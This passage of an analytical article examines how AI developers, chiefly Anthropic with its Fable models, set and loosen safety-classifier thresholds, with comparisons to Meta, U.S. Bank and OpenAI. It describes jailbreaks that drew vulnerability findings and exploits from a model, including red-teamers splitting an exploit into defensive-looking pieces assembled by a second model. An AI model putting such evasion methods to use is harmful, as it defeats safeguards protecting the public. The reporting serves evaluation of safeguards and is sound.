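By September, Anthropic's help page listed frontier model development, biology and distillation as the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. If that is right, visibility had not caused a large, lasting increase in errors, but the page gives no rates, and these categories could be among the lowest simply because cybersecurity is worse. Anthropic cites the low rates to justify billing users for requests in the three categories even when it blocks them before the model has written anything, a policy meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. This makes repeated attempts more expensive, as suggested in the section on choosing a threshold, but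 legitimate users also pay when their requests are wrongly blocked in these categories.

### 12 June to 1 July: a bypass, a suspension and a stricter classifier

Three days after launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit one. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

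Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what the bypass had allowed. Three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given the researchers access to routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company had a strong interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it used, so others can check the claim more easily.

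It still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after its own researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this is little evidence of how well it blocks other techniques. Anthropic also warned that the classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how many more. The company's own list of benign uses includes debugging, so the added false positives mostly affected customers whose work it wanted to allow.

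Judged only by harm prevented, this was a poor trade if Anthropic's tests were right, since an attacker could have got the same output from a weaker model. But one bypass had led to a suspension that took the company's best public model off sale for 19 days. For Anthropic, C_FN, the cost of a miss, therefore included what a government might do in response, and it can be large even when the missed request was nearly harmless.

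The episode also led Anthropic to propose a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, drafted with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its five levels run from informational to critical. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated informational without further scoring.

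Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably have counted as informational. Scoring misses by severity makes sense, because a leaked ransomware program and a leaked textbook exercise count equally in a miss rate. But severity depends on the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it would have been serious then but would score zero today, because every scanner already detects it.

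### 7 August: a narrower biology classifier

Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards two months after launch. It rewrote the classifier's constitution (the written rules that separate blocked from allowed content) and described benign uses in detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors and nurses more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5.

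In August, Anthropic said that the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. In September, it described the same improvement as 85% fewer triggers on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim. For example, if there had been 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch, 700 on elementary questions and 300 on research, an 85% cut in the first group alone would leave 105 elementary and 300 research fallbacks, an overall fall of about 60%. The two statements agree only if nearly all the fallbacks at launch were on elementary questions, which is possible given how much Anthropic was blocking.

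The August announcement says the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate. "Generally" could mean 99% or 90% of the time, and that difference is important for biological weapons.

Some loss of protection would be unsurprising. At launch, the classifier's task was fairly easy because it only had to recognise that a request was about biology. The new version has to distinguish a patient asking about a blood test from a researcher asking about a toxin, and attackers can now disguise their requests as permitted questions. Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at such distinctions, and its diagram also shows the boundary moving to let more requests through. The company hasn't said how much each change contributed to the 85%.

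Later that month, Anthropic tried another approach to cybersecurity. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes products that give users the stronger model's results without letting them talk to it. A user who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to steer the model towards an attack. This helps defenders who need one of the outputs offered, without changing any threshold on Fable 5.

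### 1 September: Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities

In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives two figures for the new cybersecurity safeguards. It says that they produce 60% fewer false positives, and that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. An intervention may be right or wrong, so the two figures measure the same thing only if almost all interventions are false positives.

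Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the change as a response to a major criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Part of the fall came from letting Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the safeguards still block searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software is sold. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program, so the form of the code is a hint about whether a user is defending or attacking. The hint is imperfect because attackers can read open-source code too.

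In July, Anthropic had wanted to block any search that could find flaws beyond the reach of other widely available models. Test results in the system card partly justify the new rule. In one evaluation on open-source software, with safeguards off, the underlying model made some progress in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which already allowed source-code searches. So on this test Fable 5.1 would give an attacker little extra help in finding flaws, although similar totals don't show that the models find the same ones. The new model was much better at building exploits. Given known crashes in the Firefox browser, it built a working exploit in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

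By September, the new rule allowed much of the behaviour that had preceded the worldwide suspension in June. In the June bypass, the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, once, to demonstrate an exploit. Before the September launch, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1. The attacker got the model to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic notes its current policy permits.

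Anthropic published more evidence about misses this time than it had in August:

- On a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the ceiling of the test.
- An automated attacker with up to 400 calls to the model, which could rewind and try again after each block, found Fable 5.1 about as hard to break as Fable 5.
- Testers from Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours and never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

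The second result is the most useful because Anthropic reran the attack on both models with the same revised tasks, though with only eight runs per model it could have missed a modest decline. The first result is weaker because the test evidently measures only what the new policy still blocks. Fable 5.1 could hardly have reached the ceiling if the test had counted source-code searches as harmful.

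Trajectory Labs' testers got exploits in four sessions with help from a second, less capable model. They divided the work into pieces that looked defensive or educational, such as fixes and explanations, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target and the overall aim. In three of those sessions, the weaker model assembled the exploit from these pieces. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, but it doesn't report testing this. Each additional use that the policy permits helps an attacker who works this way.

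Anthropic also has evidence of better discrimination. It had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of older Claude models' security-related traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. The sessions involved work such as secure coding and patching, which the July policy already classified as benign, so the new permission to search for vulnerabilities probably explains little of the gain. The result depends on the AI grader's labels and on traffic from users of other models.

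Fable 5.1 was still stricter than Anthropic's other models. The system card says Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger cybersecurity skills. It doesn't say wider than what, but the comparison seems to be with Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same week and warned in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its safeguards would cause extra friction. Anthropic was easing safeguards it had set very tightly three months earlier, while OpenAI was releasing a new model, much as Anthropic had done in June, so the contrast is weak evidence of which company is stricter. Comparing them properly would require sending the same requests to both services and counting the harmful requests each one missed as well as the requests it blocked.

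Anthropic has since indicated that it wants to rely more on what it knows about the user. Its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 says it is working to include "account trust signals" in its safeguards and to tune the classifiers further, but doesn't say what the signals are. If they come to apply to Fable as well, two people could send the same request and get different treatment even if neither had applied for verified access.

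### Four explanations for fewer interventions

When a company reports that its safeguards intervene less often, there are at least four possible explanations. The classifier may have become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. The company may have loosened the threshold. The policy may have become narrower, allowing requests it used to forbid. Or the company may have stopped running the classifier on some products, customers or kinds of input.

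Suppose a service receives 10 requests from attackers. Its classifier intervenes on all of them and on 990 legitimate requests, for a total of 1,000 interventions. After a change, interventions fall 60%, to 400. The table shows one way each explanation could produce that drop.

| Explanation | Attackers' requests stopped | Legitimate requests flagged | Miss rate the operator might report |
|---|---|---|---|
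| Better discrimination | 10 of 10 | 390 | 0% |
| Looser threshold | 7 of 10 | 393 | 30% |
| Narrower policy | 7 of 10 | 393 | 0% (0 of 7) |
| Less coverage | 4 of 10 | 396 | 0% (0 of 4) |

Under the narrower policy, three attackers get answers to requests that no longer count as harmful, so the miss rate excludes them. With less coverage, six attackers' requests never reach the classifier, and a test of the classifier would not include them. In three of the four cases, an operator could truthfully report 60% fewer interventions and no misses, but the classifier would still be stopping every attacker's request in only the first.

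A narrower policy may be reasonable. If the three answers are available from any other model, allowing them does little harm and may help hundreds of defenders. But readers can't judge the decision from a percentage that combines the effects of the policy change and improvements to the classifier.

The count can also fall because usage has changed. Biologists who gave up on Fable 5 in June no longer triggered its classifier in July, and a per-session count falls when sessions get shorter. Anthropic's 85% came from its own testing, which may have avoided this problem, but the company doesn't describe the test in enough detail to tell.

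Anthropic's four changes disclosed different things.

| Change | Disclosed effect on users | Disclosed about misses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: hidden safeguard made visible | Visible fallbacks, with more false positives implied | Nothing | A wider block, to withstand probing |
| July: new cybersecurity classifier | More flags in routine coding, no figure | Over 99% of one technique blocked | Stricter safeguards |
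| August: new biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | It still "generally" triggers, no rate | A boundary moved to allow more, and probably better discrimination |
| September: Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Comparisons with earlier models on harmful requests and simulated attacks | A narrower policy and better discrimination |

Only the September release included results on misses that compare the new safeguards with the old ones. But Anthropic still didn't say how much of the 60% reduction came from the new policy. If half of Fable 5's interventions had been on source-code searches, allowing those searches would have cut every 100 interventions to 50, and the classifier would have needed to remove only 10 more to reach 60%. If a tenth had been, the classifier would have had to remove 50 of the remaining 90, a large improvement.

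The baseline for the 60% cut is uncertain too. Anthropic's announcement compares Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5, which probably means the ones it had tightened in July. If that tightening had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would bring them to 60, only 40% below the launch level. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, so the September change more than reversed July's tightening.

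None of the announcements mentions running the classifiers on less traffic, but Anthropic did reduce the coverage of a related safeguard, data retention. This change would not show up in any count of interventions. At launch, Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread across many requests and identify false positives. In September, it let eligible business customers use the model without retention until its system for storing data on their own infrastructure was ready. The classifiers still check each of those customers' exchanges, but Anthropic can't search past conversations for an attack split into innocent-looking parts, the method that worked for Trajectory Labs.

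## Why businesses loosen thresholds

A strict threshold loses a company customers and sales and takes up staff time. The company can see these losses in its accounts, but the attacks that the threshold stops don't appear anywhere. Companies therefore face pressure to loosen the threshold from customer complaints, sales targets, overloaded reviewers, large customers who want exceptions, and rivals that block less.

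Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often they loosen classifiers for commercial reasons, because their internal records are rarely public. The best-documented cases come from social media, advertising and banking. None involves the safeguards on an AI model, but in each one a company decided how suspicious something had to look before an automated system acted on it. These cases probably aren't typical, since one became public after reporters saw internal documents and another through a prosecution.

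### Complaints arrive and misses don't

Suppose the classifier in the first section's example handles a million requests a day, and the operator raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. Wrongly flagged requests fall from about 10,000 to 1,000. If 2% of those users complain, daily complaints fall from 200 to 20. About 200 more attacks a day also get through, but the attackers don't report them. A manager who watches complaints, cancellations and usage will see all of them improve, so the change can look like a success even to people who are careful about safety.

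Anthropic eased the safeguards on Fable 5.1 after complaints, and Axios described the release as full of measures to retain customers. But Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve on that over time. The company may have loosened the safeguards because of the complaints, because it had already planned to, or both.

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the filters on Facebook and Instagram would need "much higher confidence" before removing a post, according to a transcript by Tech Policy Press. In remarks that Truth on the Market (2025) quoted with approval, he called this a trade-off and accepted that Meta would catch less. Meta had been removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in ten removals were mistakes.

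All four of the previous section's explanations for a fall in interventions applied to Meta. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) confirms that the company raised thresholds, made some classifiers more accurate and switched off others that made too many mistakes. Meta also stopped looking for less serious violations itself and relied on people to report them. Its rules became narrower too, and The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported that they no longer barred users from calling gay people mentally ill.

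Meta presented the change as a defence of free speech, but critics of the wider retreat from moderation suspect that companies wanted to save on computing costs or avoid accusations of political bias. Meta did raise its thresholds to reduce false positives, and it has since published figures on both kinds of error.

Meta's mistaken removals in the United States fell by half in the first quarter of 2025, and by more than 75% by the second. This drop alone is weak evidence of better accuracy because, as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reported that Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier.

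Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better guide, and it seems to have improved only modestly. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% and 92%, respectively, by mid-2026.

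When mistaken removals fall sharply but precision rises only slightly, correct removals must also have fallen sharply. For example, a service that removes 100 posts, 15 of them by mistake, makes 85 correct removals. If mistakes fall by 75% and precision rises to 90%, the service removes about 38 posts, 34 of them correctly. These numbers are only an illustration, because Meta's figures for mistakes cover the United States and its precision figures cover the world.

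Meta also estimates prevalence, which is roughly how much of what people view breaks its rules. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of content, but not for violent and graphic material on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
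| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher again | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for the reviewers who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the change in labelling makes the early and late values hard to compare. The second quarter of 2025 is more informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes, and says the company took steps to limit the damage. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall at the end of the year to changes in automated detection. So by Meta's account, loosening its enforcement exposed people to more violent material.

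Critics claim much greater harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026), threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900.

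However, the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun recommending more political content. As a share of comments, threats rose by about two-thirds, and bullying didn't rise at all. The share is better evidence than the count of whether moderation got worse, though the count may matter more to a lawmaker who receives four times as many threats. The models' labels were only about 79% accurate, which leaves a lot of room for error when roughly one comment in a thousand is a threat. Meta questioned the findings and said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025.

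The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, objected in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the change "hastily" and published nothing about any prior assessment of its effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to find out whether less automated detection would do more harm in some countries than others, especially those in or near armed conflict. A US figure for mistakes or a global average can't show those differences.

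### Targets that count money

Product teams usually have targets for usage or revenue, and false positives reduce both. Anyone who proposes a stricter threshold therefore has to explain the lost sales. Few companies have a target for the harmful content a classifier misses, so people rarely have to explain the extra misses from a looser threshold.

Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025) cites internal documents showing that Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If the systems suspected fraud but were less certain, Meta charged the advertiser more for ads, hoping to deter them.

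If the scores are accurate probabilities, a 95% cut-off is justified under the cost rule from the section on choosing a threshold only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudulent one continue at the higher price. The bank in Elkan's example refuses a $100 card payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 15%. A ban is harsher than one refused payment, which explains some of the difference. The bank also loses its own money when it approves a fraudulent payment, while Meta receives money when it runs a fraudulent ad.

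According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and noted that the limit covered both scam ads and legitimate ones blocked by mistake.

This resembles the false-positive budgets described earlier, except that catching scammers also uses up the allowance, so even a perfect classifier would eventually have to stop. A false-positive budget restricts only how many honest advertisers a team blocks. Meta estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from the scam ads that showed the clearest signs of fraud. If no other advertiser bought the freed space, $135 million would cover the removal of about 4% of those ads over six months.

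Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Other details in the documents partly support this. Meta had removed four fraudulent campaigns that together brought in $67 million a month, and losing that revenue for two months would have used almost the whole allowance. It also planned to cut scams and other banned ads from about 10.1% of its revenue in 2024 to 7.3% in 2025, a far larger change than 0.15%. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he didn't provide a better figure.

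Meta also compared its revenue from scams with the fines it expected from regulators, which were up to $1 billion. According to a November 2024 document, scam ads with a higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost. In that comparison, the cost of a missed scam ad is the fine, and victims' losses matter only if a regulator makes Meta pay for them. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

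Reports of misses also don't help if nobody acts on them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. In 2022, Meta had told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers.

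Stone later told Reuters that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year, after Meta set targets for the worst-affected countries (Carrier Management, 2025). Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams, or because people gave up reporting when nothing happened. Neither figure measures how many scam ads Meta missed.

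An AI developer has less incentive than Meta to loosen thresholds in one respect, because attackers are unlikely to provide close to a tenth of its revenue. But it faces the same risk of setting a limit on lost sales that includes correct blocks. For example, a team with a target of "no more than 0.1% of sessions interrupted" would use up part of its allowance each time it stopped an attack. As attacks became more common, it would have to loosen the threshold to stay within the target.

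### Exceptions for large customers

A large customer usually has an account manager whose job is to retain that customer, so its complaint about a block goes to someone in a position to ask for an exception. The safety team then has to weigh a contract of known value against a harm that may never happen.

At Meta, a small advertiser had to be flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud before the company blocked it. Some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down. These customers had a much looser threshold than everyone else, though the documents don't show that they asked for leniency.

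A higher limit can be fair. An advertiser that runs 100 times as many ads will collect about 100 times as many wrong flags, so a fixed limit of eight strikes would eventually remove every large advertiser, even the honest ones. Measuring strikes as a share of ads would solve that problem, but basing leniency on spending would not, because spending is a poor indicator of whether the ads are honest.

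AI developers also give some customers looser safeguards, as Anthropic does through its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic checks who the customer is and what work they do, which is relevant to whether a request is harmful. A company under commercial pressure may be tempted to treat the size of a contract as the same sort of evidence.

### More alerts than reviewers

When a person has to review each alert, the number of reviewers limits how many alerts the system can usefully raise. Suppose a team can review 500 alerts a day, and its classifier produces exactly 500 by flagging 0.05% of a million daily requests. If traffic doubles and the company doesn't hire more reviewers, the team can keep up only by raising the threshold until the classifier flags 0.025% of requests. This weakens the protection even though each request is as risky as before.

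U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, used software to search transactions for signs of money laundering. It had to investigate what the software found and report anything suspicious to the government. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes agency, describes how the bank limited the number of alerts. The bank ran 22 kinds of search and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. For much of the period from 2009 to 2014, it had between 25 and 30 investigators. An employee wrote in notes that there was a risk because the number of alerts was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

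The bank had good evidence of what it was missing. From 2007, it had investigators review samples of transactions that fell just short of the limits. In November 2011, staff concluded that over the past year an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives the range as more than 25% and up to 80%.

Such a high share just below the limits suggests that the limits were much too loose. Some employees asked the bank to lower its thresholds and investigate more, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. According to FinCEN, it stopped them because they showed that the bank was failing to deal with a continuing problem.

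Prosecutors say that managers also deliberately concealed the alert caps from the bank's main regulator, which had repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the bank's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer deleted the references to the caps.

During the later investigation, the bank reviewed six months of past transactions. This produced another 24,179 alerts and 2,121 reports, or about nine reports for every 100 alerts. The yield was lower than in the earlier tests, probably because those covered only the transactions closest to the limits. A manager might resist removing the caps because most of the extra work would not lead to a report.

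U.S. Bank's parent company accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $528 million, and prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for two years. FinCEN collected another $70 million. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) puts the total from four authorities at $613 million. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000. A hundred more investigators for five years would have cost $50 million, assuming $100,000 a year each. The penalties covered other failings too, but saving that money looks like a poor decision in hindsight, though it would have looked better to a manager who expected never to be caught.

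When an AI classifier blocks requests automatically, a company can flag a larger share of them without hiring anyone, so this pressure has less effect. It applies where a person makes the final decision, as with appeals, account bans and reports to the police. A company can also reduce reviewers' workload without raising the threshold. Meta has begun using language models to take items out of its review queues when the items are very unlikely to break its rules. This saves reviewers' time but adds another threshold, and somebody has to check the items that fall below it.

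### Rivals that block less

A blocked customer will probably leave if a competitor will answer the request, but may otherwise put up with the block. In the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, 13 of the 19 models refused no more than 6% of the benign requests, so a biologist turned away by a strict model had plenty of alternatives. Sales staff learn which competitor the customer chose, and can easily argue for a looser threshold by telling the safety team that the competitor doesn't block the same request.

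The argument that a request is less risky if other tools can already fulfill it is also partly right. Under Anthropic's July rules for Fable 5, for example, a search for software flaws counted as less risky if other tools could already find them. But such a rule makes one company's safeguards depend on everyone else's. When one developer allows a new kind of request, a second can cite it and do the same, and a third can cite both. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but the most permissive developer ends up setting the standard for all of them.

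No AI developer is publicly known to have loosened a classifier expressly to match a rival. Competition can also discourage loosening. In April 2025, a Meta review concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google, and Stone argued that legitimate advertisers don't want scams around them. Business customers may likewise prefer an AI model that is hard to misuse, especially if they offer it to the public under their own name.

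### When loosening is right

A looser threshold can be right even when the motive is commercial. Customers who complain about false positives may be right, and their complaints are the best evidence a company has about that type of error. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed to reports that the company had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. In one Oversight Board case, Meta had wrongly removed a drag artist's video for containing a slur that the artist had used about themselves. The Board noted that such errors can cost people income.

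False positives can also cause the kind of harm a classifier is meant to prevent. In the earlier example of a million requests with 10 attacks, a false-positive rate of 0.1% blocked 1,000 legitimate requests and stopped 9.5 attacks. Suppose one in a hundred of those blocks kept a defender from fixing a flaw that someone later exploited. The blocks would then have led to 10 break-ins, while the classifier prevented at most 9.5. Similarly, a patient whose question about a test result is blocked may put off seeing a doctor. Nobody has measured how often either happens, but a rule for setting the threshold that treats every false positive as a brief annoyance will set it too low.

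The other consideration is what blocked users do next. Let s be the chance that a blocked attacker gets equally good help from another system. Blocking then prevents only the remaining harm, and the cut-off becomes

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + (1 − s) × C_FN).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false positive, and attackers can't go elsewhere, the cut-off is 0.1%, as before. If blocked attackers succeed elsewhere nine times out of ten, the cut-off rises to about 1%, and the operator should let through many requests it used to block.

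Legitimate users can also switch to another system after a false positive. The company then loses a sale, but the false positive does less damage to the public if the user quickly gets an answer elsewhere, as the engineer who moved from Claude to GLM 5.3 did. It may do more damage if the new system has weaker safeguards or nobody monitors it for misuse. A company that counts every lost user as a cost of its safeguards will therefore tend to loosen them further than the public interest requires, unless the systems its users move to are much worse.

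### After a visible miss

A miss that becomes public pushes companies the other way. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees looked at the messages, and some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. OpenAI's rule was to call the police only about a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's leaders decided the case didn't meet that standard, and the company banned the account.

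On 10 February 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban.

OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that its classifier had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who found no sign of "credible and imminent planning". The threshold in dispute was the written standard the reviewers applied. A stricter classifier would have sent them more accounts but would not have changed their decision on this one.

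OpenAI had weighed the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that a police visit can cause when there is little evidence. Before the shooting, an unnecessary visit was the more likely error, and the person visited could complain. After the shooting, OpenAI faced a missed case with eight victims, and Canadian ministers were threatening legislation.

BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that OpenAI's new procedure makes more allowance for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a time. The company said it would refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account to the police if it discovered it today. It attributed the change to work with mental-health and policing experts over the previous several months, so the change may have begun before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the new procedure had taken effect but got no answer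 (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*).

The minister also asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the police, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that more users would be wrongly flagged as a result. He recalled that automated searches for child abuse images had flagged parents who photographed their children in the bath. He said any such system has to decide at some point whether a person is role-playing, describing a fantasy or being serious.

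Geist's warning is hard to dismiss because so few of the people who discuss violence intend to commit it. Suppose a million people discuss violence with a chatbot and 10 of them intend to commit it. If reviewers wrongly refer only one in a thousand of the others, the police will receive about 1,000 reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) preferred requiring AI companies to disclose more about how they handle these cases.

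The pressure continued in September 2026, when British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). No court has yet tested the claim. At the end of October, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). It gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people it referred posed a danger.

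OpenAI also announced tighter limits on what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. The limits will apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. A historian writing about an attack will therefore get the same restricted answer as someone who wants to copy it.

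## How protection weakens without anyone deciding it

Meta's executives and U.S. Bank's managers knew they were limiting enforcement, but protection can also weaken without anyone choosing it. A relaxation is any change after which a system stops fewer harmful requests, even if the threshold hasn't changed. It is a silent relaxation if no accountable person approved it on the record.

### Eleven months without a biology filter

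Anthropic's *Risk Report* disclosed the best-documented case in August 2026. Anthropic uses outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

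The cause was a software flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off blocking. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the same account and adds that the flag also switched off alert logging. The flag itself may have been sensible, because an AI company's staff have good reasons to use an unfiltered model for some work. But it also covered tens of thousands of people whom other companies had hired, often without checks that would have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker.

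The filters had never run on these platforms, so there was no drop in protection for anyone to notice, and an alarm for sudden drops would not have gone off. But anyone who checked would have found the absence of flags odd. Anthropic's later system flagged 0.05% of ordinary users' traffic, and at that rate the classifiers would have produced about 66,000 flags on these platforms, though the real number could be far from that because contractors' conversations differ from ordinary ones. Anthropic's February risk report did not cover the platforms as a source of risk.

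To find out what had happened, Anthropic ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to break the model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. This is reassuring, but the review would have missed any misuse Sonnet 5 did not flag.

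Anthropic also confirmed in April that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

### Settings that are easy to change

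A small edit to a configuration file can have the same effect as Anthropic's flag. On Google's developer service, a program can send a threshold for each kind of harm with its request. Any kind it leaves out gets the default, which is off for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A programmer who deletes a line that looks redundant may therefore turn off a filter. The program keeps working, and users see nothing unusual unless they receive something harmful. The code's history records the deletion, but a reviewer may overlook one missing line among hundreds.

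An administrator can also move a setting in the wrong direction by mistake. One of Microsoft's tables labels the setting that flags content at low severity and above "least restrictive", and the setting that flags only the most severe content "most restrictive". These labels appear to be reversed, so an administrator who trusts them and picks "most restrictive" will get the setting that flags the least content.

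Some suppliers place tighter limits on turning off harm filters than on changing related settings. Microsoft requires approval before a customer turns its harm filters partly or fully off, but any customer can change the severity thresholds or turn off prompt shields, which detect jailbreaks. A customer can therefore raise the threshold from medium to high severity without approval, which lets all medium-severity content through.

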